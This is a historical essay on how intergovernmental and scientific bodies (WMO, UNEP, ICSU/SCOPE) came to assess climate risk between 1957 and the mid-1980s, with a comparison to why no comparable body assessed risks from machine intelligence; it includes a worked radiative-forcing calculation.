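# From Villach 1985 to the IPCC: how intergovernmental bodies took up climate risk, and why none took up machine intelligence

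## The bodies involved and the question about machine intelligence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments. Every five to seven years, scientists report to it on what research has established about global warming. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), created it in 1988. In 1985, they and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) had brought climate researchers together in Villach, Austria, and the researchers had told governments to start preparing policy on greenhouse gases. By 1992, governments had a climate treaty ready for signature.

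The concern that machines with general abilities could escape human control or act against human interests was in print by 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in *Science*. In contrast to climate risk, no intergovernmental body assessed it for decades, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on artificial intelligence only in August 2025. Without knowing what the climate bodies were and what each could do, it is hard to judge whether the long neglect came from a lack of institutions or from a subject that gave institutions too little to work on.

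### The greenhouse effect

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere fairly easily and warms the land and sea, which give off the heat as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb much of that infrared and send part of it back down. Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. If its surface radiated this energy straight to space, it would settle at about −18°C, but the actual average near the ground is about 15°C. Extra carbon dioxide, chiefly from burning coal, oil and gas, raises the height from which infrared escapes to space. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet gains more energy than it loses until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. Researchers usually express the strength of the effect as the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. A 1967 study estimated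 this warming at 2°C, according to a history of the IPCC's origins by the International Science Council, ICSU's successor.

### Intergovernmental and non-governmental bodies

The members of an intergovernmental body are states, which set its programme and budget. The UN Economic and Social Council (1968), the UN organ that deals with specialised agencies and outside organisations, counted any international organisation not established by an agreement between governments as non-governmental. Government authorities could choose some of its members, as long as this did not interfere with the free expression of its views.

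That test determined how an organisation could take part in the Council's work. A specialised UN agency such as WMO could join the Council's deliberations without a vote. A non-governmental organisation could have only consultative status, in one of several grades. Organisations in Category I, whose work touched most of the Council's business, could ask a committee to place an item on the provisional agenda. Organisations in Category II, with competence in a few fields, could not, but they could send observers and submit written statements. The UN circulated these statements in full to the Council if they were no longer than 500 words, or 2,000 for Category I organisations.

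The UN Economic and Social Council's *List of Non-Governmental Organizations in Consultative Status* (1981) includes ICSU among 204 organisations in Category II. The International Chamber of Commerce was in Category I. On paper, then, the world's businesses had a better claim to raise the climate at the Council than its scientific academies did. *ECOSOC Resolution 1996/31* (1996) shows that the Council kept the restriction when it rewrote its rules.

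These rules had limited importance, because they governed only one UN organ and ICSU could also reach officials through the academies in each capital and through programmes it ran jointly with WMO. But both routes depended on others being willing to pass on its message.

### WMO, UNEP and ICSU

WMO grew out of the International Meteorological Organization, which directors of national weather services had run since 1879. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) recounts that the older organization had no official standing with any government and depended on haphazard contributions, so governments often ignored it. In 1947, states negotiated a convention in Washington that made the work intergovernmental, and WMO took over in 1951.

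WMO's members are states and territories with their own weather services. Under the convention, which WMO's *Basic Documents No. 1* (2013) reprints with later amendments, all members meet in a congress about every four years, and each member's principal delegate should be the director of its weather service. The person casting a country's vote is therefore usually both a meteorologist and a government official. Members share the costs in proportions that the congress sets. They agree to do their utmost to carry out its decisions, but a member that finds a technical resolution impracticable need only tell the secretary-general why.

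Unlike the other two, WMO had a permanent system of observation. Its members ran the stations, and it set the standards that made temperature readings comparable between countries. A 1951 agreement also obliges the Economic and Social Council to put items that WMO proposes on its agenda, after any necessary consultation. WMO's weakness was its narrow remit, which covers weather, water and related geophysics. Led by heads of weather services, it had little reason to go into energy policy or ecology.

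UNEP has a wider remit and fewer resources of its own. The UN General Assembly founded it in December 1972 through *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation*. The Assembly elected 58 states to UNEP's Governing Council for three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. (Since 2012 all 193 UN members have belonged to the assembly that replaced the council, according to UNEP's *Partnering with Member States*.) The UN's regular budget paid for the council's meetings and a small secretariat, while programmes depended on voluntary government contributions to an Environment Fund. Such funding is precarious, and in 2024 fewer than half of UNEP's members contributed.

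The founding resolution made up for some of this. It charged the Governing Council with watching for "emerging environmental problems of wide international significance" and making sure that governments gave them adequate consideration. UNEP's Executive Director could bring any matter he thought needed attention before the council's fifty-eight member governments. The Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba held that post from 1975 to 1992. The fund could also pay organisations outside the UN for work on UNEP's programmes, so UNEP could initiate and finance an assessment while others did the science.

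ICSU had no states as members. It began in Brussels in 1931 with 40 national scientific bodies and 8 international unions, according to the encyclopedia article *International Council for Science*. A union is the worldwide association of one branch of science, such as geodesy and geophysics. By the mid-1980s ICSU had 71 national academies and research councils and 20 unions, according to Crump's *Funding Crunch, Politics Plague Science Council*. It merged with its social-science counterpart in 2018 to form today's International Science Council.

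ICSU's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2011), a later text than the one in force in 1985, give each national member one vote and each union as many votes as there are national members divided by the number of unions. Under this rule, the mid-1980s membership of 71 national members and 20 unions would have given each union 3.55 votes. The unions, which represented disciplines such as physics and biology, would together have had as many votes as all the national academies. Votes on finance are weighted differently, perhaps because the national members contribute much more money. In accounts from ICSU's last years, published in the International Science Council's *Administration & Governance*, members' dues came to about €2.4 million of a total income of €5.9 million, while the unions paid about €0.17 million.

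ICSU had little money. Crump gave its whole budget as $2 million, against $35 million for the science programme of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO helped to support ICSU and had just cut its contribution by nearly half, to $329,000, after the United States and the United Kingdom left the agency. But ICSU could call on scientists from any discipline and set up a new committee when a problem fell between disciplines, as it did in 1969 with the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). Scientists didn't need government approval to take part. ICSU's rules also forbade political statements or actions that would disturb its activities, which made it a tolerable meeting place for scientists from both sides of the Cold War but also made it unlikely to campaign.

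### Research, assessment and negotiation

These bodies took part in three kinds of work that are easily confused. One is research, which produces new findings. For example, Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii with money from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and by 1961 he had data showing a steady rise.

An assessment is an organised review of existing research, meant to inform decisions. The scientists who write one read the published work, judge how far the findings agree, and state how confident a reader can be in them. This takes time and money and earns a scientist less credit than a discovery does, so somebody usually has to commission it. Scientists had been researching carbon dioxide for two decades before anyone made much effort to bring the findings together. The International Science Council names a 1977 review by the US National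 Academy of Sciences, written for other scientists, as an initial attempt.

Negotiation is bargaining among governments over what each will do and who will bear the cost. It succeeds when governments agree to a text, even if the science behind the text is poor. Governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention, and when they began they already had the IPCC's first report, which was an assessment.

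Scientists took some care to keep assessment separate from policy. The American Institute of Physics recounts a press conference held after SCOPE had issued a report. When journalists asked a leader of the work what governments should do, he answered that they should read the report. Asked what they should do next, he said they should read it again. The separation was less clean than his answers imply, since scientists at international meetings often haggled over every word of a joint statement. Still, the distinction matters for machine intelligence, because assessment was missing for most of the period. People wrote papers about the risk, and governments eventually made rules about AI, but for decades no international body commissioned a review of what anyone knew about the risk.

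### Dates from 1957 to 1992

- 1957–58: International Geophysical Year; Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements begin.
- 1967: ICSU and WMO set up the Global Atmospheric Research Program.
- 1972: The UN General Assembly founds UNEP.
- 1979: First World Climate Conference, Geneva; launch of the World Climate Programme.
- 1985: Villach conference of WMO, UNEP and ICSU.
- 1986: The same three bodies form the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.
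- 1988: WMO and UNEP create the IPCC.
- 1990: First IPCC assessment report.
- 1992: UN Framework Convention on Climate Change opens for signature, Rio de Janeiro.

### What a scientific host does

A scientific host is a standing international body that can bring a risk described in scientific journals to the attention of governments. It has four functions: it gathers data on the problem or pays others to; it convenes scientists across borders and disciplines; it writes assessments, or commissions and pays for them; and it can put an item before governments in a forum where they have to deal with it. The body must be standing because a single conference can convene scientists and even assess the risk, but nobody remains afterwards to press its findings on governments.

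| Body | Gathers data | Convenes scientists | Writes assessments | Puts items before governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMO | Yes, through national weather services | Yes, mainly meteorologists | Yes, within its field | Yes, in its own congress and at the UN |
| UNEP | Pays others to do so | Yes, usually with partners | Commissions and pays for them | Yes, through its Governing Council |
| ICSU | Yes, through research programmes | Yes, in any discipline | Yes, through SCOPE | Only through academies or partners |

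ICSU was more important than the table suggests if read strictly, with WMO as a complete host and ICSU as an incomplete one. WMO's assessments would have focused mainly on the physics of the atmosphere, and making the case that warming was dangerous also required people who knew about crops, forests and the sea. The three bodies together acted as one host for climate, each covering something the others did badly.

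The four functions also have to be tested separately for each risk, because a body can have members, money and a seat at the UN and still be unable to host a particular one. WMO was well placed to take up carbon dioxide because its members were already measuring the air for weather forecasts, which governments had been paying for long before they worried about warming. These advantages would not have helped with a danger outside WMO's field.

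### The comparison with machine intelligence

Computing had several international organisations. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a non-governmental federation of national computing societies, dates from 1960, the year of Wiener's article. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), a Rome-based organisation of states, lasted until 1988. In 1980 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers held Category II status at the UN Economic and Social Council, the same grade as ICSU. The engineers therefore had as much formal access to the Council as the scientists behind the Villach conference, so access alone seems unlikely to explain the different outcomes. If institutions made the difference, the more likely reason is that ICSU had WMO and UNEP as partners on climate, while no intergovernmental body with comparable reach took a similar interest in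 intelligent machines.

A serious rival explanation is that machine intelligence had no host because there was too little evidence to work with. By 1961 the greenhouse problem had a measured quantity that was rising and a physical theory that tied it to temperature, whereas the machine-intelligence problem had only an argument about machines that nobody had built. Even a well-funded host might have convened a panel in 1965 or 1975 and found very little for it to assess. On this view, creating a host earlier would have changed little. Both explanations can be partly true, since a standing body might have helped produce the measurements whose absence made the subject look unready, much as the Geophysical Year paid for Keeling's.

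## Research networks and the World Climate Programme, 1957–1983

### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year, which ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958, paid for Keeling's first carbon dioxide measurements. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) organised it. ICSU's geophysicists had helped to run an International Polar Year in 1932–33, and a small group of scientists now wanted coordinated measurements of the whole planet. Researchers from 67 countries on both sides of the Cold War took part, although mainland China stayed away in protest at Taiwan's participation. According to the American Institute of Physics, the organisers also hoped to persuade their governments to spend about a billion dollars more on research.

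Governments funded the International Geophysical Year largely because data on the oceans and the upper air had military uses, and because Washington and Moscow each wanted prestige and a look at what the other was doing. Both announced their first satellites as contributions to the Year. Climate change ranked low among the priorities, and the official reports barely mentioned computer modelling of the atmosphere. But there was so much new money that some of it reached people working on questions related to climate, including Keeling. According to the American Institute of Physics, his warning about rising carbon dioxide might otherwise have come a decade or more later. Other teams began drilling into the Greenland ice, which turned out to hold a record of past climates.

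ICSU created a system of World Data Centres to keep the results. The United States ran one set of centres, the Soviet Union ran another, and European countries and Japan shared a third. ICSU had little money, and the host countries paid for the centres. The system grew to as many as 52 centres and lasted until 2008.

No organisation was responsible for working out what the data meant for governments, and the data had large gaps. Even at the height of the International Geophysical Year, only one station was reporting high-altitude winds for a stretch of the South Pacific that spanned a seventh of the Earth's circumference. Nobody could forecast the weather properly with gaps like that, let alone model the climate. Governments paid for the next step because they wanted better forecasts.

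### The Global Atmospheric Research Programme

By 1961 American satellites could photograph clouds over the whole globe, but the pictures were of limited use until meteorologists could check them against measurements from the ground. President John F. Kennedy took the problem to the UN General Assembly that year, proposing that all nations cooperate in weather prediction "and eventually in weather control". He mentioned a better understanding of climate as one likely benefit. The Assembly responded with Resolution 1721, which asked WMO and ICSU to work together on the new opportunities.

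Zillman (2009), in *A History of Climate Activities*, traces two programmes to this resolution. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau and Viktor Bugaev of the Soviet weather service planned the World Weather Watch, WMO's own programme, which became a permanent system for collecting and exchanging observations. The Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) took longer. ICSU was determined to take part in the research, but its mostly academic members often saw things differently from the government services in WMO, and the two organisations did not reach agreement until 1967.

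Under the agreement, a joint committee of scientists decided what research the programme should do. *GARP組織委員会第一回会合報告*, a report by Ogura, a Japanese member, on the committee's first session in Geneva in April 1968, lists twelve members from ten countries, including two Americans and two Soviets. The committee sent its proposals to both parent bodies, and work went ahead on those they approved. A small full-time staff in Geneva did the planning, panels of specialists designed each project, and boards of government representatives found the money and equipment. Participating countries also had national panels. The advantage of this seemingly cumbersome structure was that scientists chose the questions, and the people who controlled ships and satellites had agreed to supply them.

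GARP's main aim was to improve weather forecasts. These reached only three to five days ahead, according to UCAR's *Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) Records*, an archive held by an American consortium of universities, and the planners hoped to extend them beyond two weeks. The second aim was to study climate, which rests on the same physics. A forecasting model starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment and calculates, in short steps, how air, heat and moisture will move. Small errors at the start grow until the forecast for any particular day is useless, but the averages and the odds of extremes may still be realistic. WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979) defined climate as these long-run statistics. A researcher can therefore run a similar model for many simulated years, once with the present amount of carbon dioxide and once with double, and compare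 the averages.

The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin was the committee's first chairman, from 1968 to 1971. He had become known for his equations for computer forecasting and then, in the late 1950s, turned to the chemistry of carbon dioxide, so he knew both halves of the programme's work. The American Institute of Physics suggests that his colleagues chose him more for his skill in explaining things and listening to people who disagreed than for this knowledge. He also came from a neutral country, which helped.

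In 1974, the GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment sent about 40 ships and a dozen aircraft from 20 nations to the tropical Atlantic to measure how heat and moisture rise from the ocean through tall clouds. The historian Conway writes in *The World According to GARP* that 70 nations were contributing to GARP at its height in the mid-1970s.

Climate research remained a low priority. One scientist recalled that his colleagues considered it very subordinate to forecasting, and some people questioned whether WMO should continue with climatology at all. Outside pressure helped keep it going. As environmental concern spread in the late 1960s, WMO set up a working group on climate forecasts and called for worldwide monitoring of carbon dioxide and other pollutants. In a foreword reproduced by the climate-history site All Our Yesterdays, Bolin noted that the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm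 had recommended that WMO and ICSU continue the programme.

Experts from 14 nations had met in Stockholm the year before to prepare for that conference. They could not agree whether greenhouse gases would warm the Earth more than pollution would cool it, but they agreed that human activity might shift the climate dangerously within a hundred years. Their report was required reading for delegates to the UN conference, which led to the founding of UNEP.

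### The 1979 weather experiment and its panel of governments

The programme culminated in the Global Weather Experiment, also called the First GARP Global Experiment. *世界気候会議と世界気候計画* (Katayama 1979), a Japanese account of that year's climate meetings, gives its dates as December 1978 to November 1979. The plan called for five geostationary satellites, two polar-orbiting satellites, more than forty ships, and aircraft and automatic buoys to cover the emptiest parts of the oceans. According to the International Science Council, over 140 countries took part. WMO used the results to redesign the World Weather Watch, and climate researchers gained a global dataset for studying how conditions vary between seasons and years.

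Only the governments that owned the ships could send them where scientists wanted them, so the experiment had a panel of governments, the Intergovernmental Panel on the First GARP Global Experiment. It attracted little notice outside meteorology. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, mentions it because the Swedish meteorologist Bo Döös, who worked with it in the mid-1970s, later proposed a similar panel to assess climate change. Döös had been on the programme's Geneva planning staff since at least 1971. He appears with Bolin and Bugaev in a photograph of the organising committee in the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Sixth Session of the Joint WMO/ICSU GARP Organizing Committee (JOC)*.

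By the end of the decade, WMO and ICSU had a working agreement, a planning staff, a committee that governments trusted, and a group of scientists who had dealt with one another for years. They had acquired these without having to persuade any government that global warming was dangerous.

### The expert panels of 1974 and 1975

Climate came to the UN's attention in the 1970s mostly because of drought and cold. The Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, had suffered a five-year drought and famine. Harvests failed in the Soviet Union in 1972, and a run of severe northern winters led some journalists to write about a coming ice age. In 1974 a special session of the General Assembly asked WMO to study climate change.

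Accounts differ slightly on what WMO did next. Zillman describes one expert panel, which WMO's Executive Committee set up at the Assembly's request and which worked from 1974 to 1977. Agrawala counts two, one that the committee created in 1974 and a similar one in 1975 under the Assembly's mandate. The important product was a final report in 1977, which largely dismissed talk of global cooling and reaffirmed that greenhouse gases should warm the planet, but put more stress on using existing knowledge to cope with natural variations such as droughts.

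This was an assessment, published in the same year as the US National Academy of Sciences' review, but it didn't lead to any policy. Agrawala thinks the science of the mid-1970s was too sketchy to justify interest from policymakers. The small size of the field supports him, since scientists around the world published only about 75 papers on any aspect of climate change in 1975. The panel's work did, however, prompt WMO to start planning a climate programme with other UN agencies and, in mid-1977, to call a world conference.

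### The World Climate Conference

The World Climate Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 23 February 1979. Its chairman, Robert White, had run the US weather service, represented the United States at WMO and helped to found the World Weather Watch. White (1978), in *The World Climate Conference*, had announced it as a meeting of experts who would attend in a personal capacity, not as government representatives.

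Before the conference, the organisers commissioned review papers and had the speakers discuss them at Laxenburg, near Vienna, in April 1978. About 350 people heard the finished papers in the first week. Zillman says the participants came from 53 countries and 24 international organisations. In the second week a smaller group, more than 120 people according to WMO, split into working groups and drafted the recommendations.

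The conference proceedings don't support the International Science Council's later description of the conference as almost exclusively concerned with the physics of climate and short of contributions from other disciplines. Of the 25 main papers, 14 deal with the effects of climate on people, including papers on health, forestry, fisheries and economics, and one speaker came from an oil industry forum. The criticism is fairer if it means that the participants made little effort to reach politicians or the public.

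Participants in the 1979 World Climate Conference unanimously adopted a declaration that appealed to nations to make full use of what was already known about climate, to improve that knowledge, and "to foresee and to prevent" harmful changes caused by people. The declaration said with some confidence that burning fossil fuels, clearing forests and changing the use of land had raised carbon dioxide by about 15 per cent in a century. It called it "plausible" that more carbon dioxide would contribute to a gradual warming, and said some effects might be detectable before 2000 and significant before the middle of the twenty-first century. It also warned that nuclear war might change the climate on a large scale.

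The declaration says that the time before serious effects appeared would be similar to the time needed to redirect much of the world economy, "if necessary". The American Institute of Physics reads the declaration as advice that governments should start preparing to redirect their economies, but the wording is weaker than that. A reader could infer that waiting for proof would be risky, since by then it might be too late to change the energy supply, but the declaration does not say so. Its practical recommendations concern research, data, the use of climate information and studies of impacts.

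### Why the conference did not ask for ministers or emission limits

WMO's Executive Committee had asked the conference whether governments should hold a further meeting at ministerial level, and White put the question to the participants in his opening speech. He said they should consider recommending political action if they thought there was a high probability of significant change. He added that it would also be useful for governments to know if science couldn't reliably predict the future.

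The participants were nearer to the second position. The working group on human influences reported that rising carbon dioxide had not yet produced a measurable warming. Some parts of the northern hemisphere had been cooling for decades, and nobody knew whether this would continue. The summary of the first week's discussion described models of greenhouse warming as accurate to perhaps a factor of two. The declaration acknowledged that the details of regional changes, which matter most to a farmer or an energy minister, were poorly understood. The working group on impacts went further and found little agreement among scientists on the size or timing of future changes.

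More directly, a call for limits on emissions would have contradicted much of the evidence the conference had just heard. Speakers on several different aspects of climate had concluded that there was no immediate need to regulate human activities, and an economic study had reached a similar view. The working group on human influences wrote that if the world had to curtail its use of fossil fuels, only worldwide action would be effective, and some countries would gain while others bore considerable costs. This accurately described the later difficulty, but it gave little reason to bring in ministers before the science was firmer.

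The design of the conference probably mattered too. Four of the five working groups matched the four parts of a climate programme that WMO was already drafting, so support for the programme was the natural outcome. White had also warned participants against raising hopes or fears beyond what the science warranted. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, notes that participants discussed action to prevent climate change but ended by recommending more research.

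WMO's member states took the same view two months later. At their congress in April and May 1979, they considered a ministerial conference and a mechanism for governments and agencies to coordinate all the climate work, and decided that both were premature. The decision seems defensible on the evidence they had, but it meant that governments still had no forum in which they had to respond to findings about carbon dioxide.

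### The parts of the World Climate Programme

The congress approved the World Climate Programme. According to Zillman, WMO kept the parts closest to the work of weather services and looked for partners for the rest.

| Part | Purpose | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect climate records and make them available | WMO, through its commission for climatology |
| Applications | Help planners in farming, water, energy and health to use climate information | WMO |
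| Impact studies | Find out how climate affects economies and societies | UNEP, at WMO's invitation |
| Research | Establish how far climate is predictable and how far people influence it | WMO and ICSU jointly |

A small office in WMO kept the programme's parts in touch. In June 1979 WMO's secretary-general sent the UN Economic and Social Council the conference's declaration and the congress's resolution in a twelve-page document, *World Climate Programme* (1979). ICSU, which had only consultative status, could not have put the matter before the Council so easily.

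The research part had the best start because it inherited GARP's organisation, including administrative support from WMO. It also had a small staff and an independent scientific committee. The heads of WMO and ICSU signed an agreement in October and November 1979, and its bodies began work in January 1980, according to *World Climate Research Programme in Japan*. One early project combined images from several countries' weather satellites into a single record of the world's clouds.

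It had no significant research budget, however. Scientists agreed internationally on what most needed study and who should do it, then asked their own governments for the money, citing the international plan in support. ICSU could help through its national academies. In June 1980, for instance, the American meteorologist Thomas Malone wrote on ICSU's behalf to the president of the Science Council of Japan to ask for active Japanese participation.

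Studies of how a warmer climate would affect harvests or fisheries required biologists, economists and geographers, who had no equivalent of the World Weather Watch and little experience of working with climate modellers. The conference's working group on impacts had suggested fewer than a dozen projects for 1980–83, with funding to be sought from any willing national or international source. Putting UNEP in charge of impact studies made Tolba directly responsible for finding out how climate change would affect people.

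### Villach in 1980 and 1983

In the autumn of 1980, UNEP, WMO and ICSU brought scientists to Villach for a meeting on carbon dioxide, chaired by Bolin. The sponsors wanted an assessment they could use to guide their own work and advise governments. Participants reviewed where the gas came from, how much of it the oceans and plants absorbed, how much would stay in the air, how far this would warm the planet, and what the warming might do to ice, ecosystems and economies. An error in answering the early questions carries through to the later ones, which is one reason to have specialists in each question examine them together.

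The scientists concluded that serious impacts were probable enough to require an international commitment to research, but that the uncertainties made it premature to draw up a plan for how governments should manage carbon dioxide. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who was there, later told the International Science Council that this was when the scientists convinced themselves the problem was serious. His recollection comes from long after the event, but it is compatible with the cautious statement of the time, since they could believe the danger was real without knowing enough to say which measures would be worth their cost.

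The statement did not circulate widely. On the train home, Bolin and some of the others talked about the need for something broader, deeper and more international. The three sponsors agreed on another assessment, due in 1985. From 1982, researchers in Stockholm worked on the study that became the SCOPE report, and UNEP provided most of the money.

The sponsors held a smaller meeting at Villach in 1983 on how sensitive ecosystems and societies were to climate change. It was meant to help biologists learn what information climate models could provide, and modellers learn which variables biologists could use. A forecast of average global temperature, for example, is little help to someone studying a crop that fails when rain doesn't come in a particular month.

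The report's introduction also updated the 1980 figures, and Franz found that they had hardly changed. Scientists now thought that the air had contained less carbon dioxide before industrialisation than they had assumed, so they put the rise to date at 22 to 31 per cent. They still expected about 440 parts per million by 2025. Models still gave a warming of 1.5 to 4°C, but the report cautioned that the true range might be wider because the models left out feedbacks that could be important. The participants recommended further work on impacts and made no proposals about emissions.

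## How ICSU's environment committee assessed carbon dioxide and nuclear winter

The carbon dioxide study begun in Stockholm in 1982 was one of two large assessments that SCOPE, ICSU's environment committee, had under way in those years. The other dealt with nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The carbon dioxide study went to the 1985 Villach conference, and three years later governments had a permanent panel on climate change. About 300 scientists worked on the nuclear winter study, but no permanent body followed it.

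SCOPE assessed carbon dioxide and nuclear winter in much the same way. It recruited scientists to review existing findings, raised outside money for travel and assistants, and published the result as a book. Contributions from its 36 member academies of science could cover little more than planning a big project.

### The carbon dioxide report

The International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm housed the carbon dioxide study and paid part of the cost. UNEP was the largest funder, and the other funders were WMO, ICSU and SCOPE, the Swedish Board for Energy Research, and the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Franz quotes the report's reason for the study: national groups, notably in the United States, had already assessed the problem, but it crossed borders, and an international review could inform debate and perhaps later help governments plan a response.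 UNEP and WMO therefore already expected to use the study when they funded it.

The result was a book of more than 500 pages, *The Greenhouse Effect, Climatic Change, and Ecosystems* (1986). Bolin edited it with Döös, R. A. Warrick and the environmental scientist Jill Jäger. Other scientists reviewed the chapters, which were arranged in order of cause and effect. Energy researchers estimated how much carbon dioxide people would emit, and Bolin worked out how much would stay in the air. Further chapters covered other gases, climate model predictions, evidence from past temperatures, and sea level. The last part dealt with farming, forests and other land ecosystems.

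Bolin wrote or co-wrote three of the first six chapters, including the opening synthesis, so a fairly small group shaped the main message. The book had no chapter on fisheries, health, or the cost of burning less fuel, so it would have been of little use to a finance minister.

The committee's assessment reported that carbon dioxide had risen from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984. Scientists knew roughly how much people had released by burning fuel and clearing land, so they could attribute the rise to human activity. How fast it would continue depended on demand for energy. In the highest scenario, carbon dioxide doubled by about 2050. In the middle one it doubled near the end of the twenty-first century, and in the lowest only after 2100.

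They expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 5.5°C once it had fully adjusted, about as much as it has warmed since the last ice age. The sea might rise by 20 to 165 centimetres. They also expected profound effects on ecosystems and farming, but lacked the data to say much about crops at particular latitudes.

Little of this was a scientific advance. The temperature range was wider than the 1.5 to 4.5°C in a 1979 US National Academy of Sciences report, although researchers now understood the carbon cycle better and had more confidence in their methods. Franz also points out that carbon dioxide rises more slowly in these scenarios than in the assessments from Villach in 1980 and the US academy in 1983. On carbon dioxide alone, governments would have had more time than under the earlier assessments, but the other greenhouse gases brought the date forward.

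### Ramanathan's result on the other gases

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation most strongly in one band of wavelengths, and the air already contains enough of it to absorb nearly everything in the middle of that band. Extra carbon dioxide absorbs mainly at the edges, so each further tonne has a smaller effect than the one before. Methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, absorb at other wavelengths, some of them in the "window" through which heat would otherwise escape to space. CFCs are also so scarce that added molecules absorb almost as much as those already there, so a few parts per billion can have a significant effect.

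In 1985 the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues estimated how much warming about 30 trace gases might cause. They extended the observed trends fifty years ahead and used a simplified model of the atmosphere. They found that the gases other than carbon dioxide could together be as important as carbon dioxide.

The paper reached Bolin's group towards the end of its work, and he later wrote that climate change had suddenly become much more urgent. The idea was about ten years old. Franz notes that the US National Research Council had argued in 1983 that research should not focus on carbon dioxide alone, and that countries might find it easier to agree on limits for the other gases. Ramanathan's team supplied better numbers for this argument when an international group was ready to use them.

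Scientists and officials gave different estimates of the warming from the other gases. The SCOPE report put it at about half of that from carbon dioxide, while a UNEP paper on the ozone layer allowed for an effect as large as carbon dioxide's or larger. Using its lower estimate, the SCOPE report concluded that all the gases together might equal a doubling of carbon dioxide as early as the 2020s. But it called the data on the other gases "inadequate as a basis for policy decisions" on limiting them.

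### Calculating the equivalent doubling

A later formula makes the estimate easy to check. It gives the radiative forcing, which is the extra energy the planet takes in, before it has had time to warm, because the concentration of a gas has changed. For carbon dioxide:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre

Here C is the new concentration, C₀ is the old one and ln is the natural logarithm, which is used because each extra tonne has less effect than the one before. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2, about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting concentration.

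Scientists in the early 1980s expected carbon dioxide to reach about 440 parts per million by 2025, 1.6 times the pre-industrial level of roughly 275. That increase would produce a forcing of about 2.5 watts per square metre. Other greenhouse gases would add half as much again, bringing the total to about 3.8 watts per square metre, slightly more than the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide alone.

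| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Forcing from carbon dioxide (W/m²) | With half as much again for other gases (W/m²) | Share of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 343, measured in 1984 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 48% |
| 425, roughly the level in 2025 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 440, forecast for 2025 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 102% |

This formula dates from 1998, too late for the SCOPE authors to have used it. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published its constant in *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases* after running three detailed models of how radiation passes through the atmosphere. Their estimate of carbon dioxide forcing was 15 per cent below the IPCC's earlier figure. A revision by Etminan (2016) changed the forcing for 1750–2011 by less than 1 per cent, although the difference grows to about 10 per cent at 2,000 parts per million.

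The constant does not affect the date if the other gases always add half of whatever carbon dioxide contributes, because it then cancels from both sides of the comparison. An equivalent doubling arrives when carbon dioxide reaches 1.59 times its old level, or about 437 parts per million. The concentration has lately been rising by about 2.5 parts per million a year, which would take it from 425 to 437 around 2030.

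That is close to the SCOPE date, but the result depends heavily on the assumption of one half. If the other gases had matched carbon dioxide, the threshold would have been 389 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in about 2010. The IPCC put the forcing between 1750 and 1998 at 2.43 watts, with 1.46 from carbon dioxide, so the other gases had added about two-thirds as much as carbon dioxide had. By then, according to the IPCC's *Working Group I*, the concentrations of some CFCs and related gases were growing more slowly or falling. SCOPE's estimate has therefore held up better than the claim that the other gases would equal carbon dioxide, partly because governments restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer.

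The full warming would lag behind the doubling of carbon dioxide, because the oceans take decades or longer to heat up. The calculation also leaves out the cooling effect of sulphate particles from burning coal and oil.

### How ICSU came to study nuclear war

In April 1982 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, published a set of papers on the effects of nuclear war. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had meant to write theirs about the ozone layer and air quality, but they ended up suggesting that smoke from burning cities and forests might block enough sunlight to change the weather profoundly.

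SCOPE's general assembly met in Ottawa that June and declared that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat". In September ICSU's assembly asked for an "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable" report on the effects of such a war. According to SCOPE's *Foreword*, the project, called ENUWAR for "environmental effects of nuclear war", had an office at the University of Essex and a steering committee of nine under the British scientist Sir Frederick Warner. The members included Crutzen, G. K. Skryabin of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and M. G. K. Menon of India's Planning Commission. Thomas Malone represented ICSU.

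The scientists came from more than 30 countries. The Soviet academy hosted a workshop in Leningrad, and there were others in New Delhi, Caracas, Melbourne, and Hiroshima and Tokyo. At Hiroshima the participants could see what one small bomb had done to people. The Soviet modellers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgy Golitsyn collaborated on the volume about physical effects. But *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), as that volume was called, had five main authors who all worked in Australia, West Germany or the United States. Two had posts at Lawrence Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons, so it would have been hard to dismiss the group as a peace campaign.

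The scientists volunteered their time, the Royal Society in London paid for the office, and American foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, paid for much of the travel. SCOPE's list of funders includes neither WMO nor UNEP. The United Nations University hosted a workshop, but no intergovernmental body with the power to act on the findings had a stake in the work.

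### From fires to temperature

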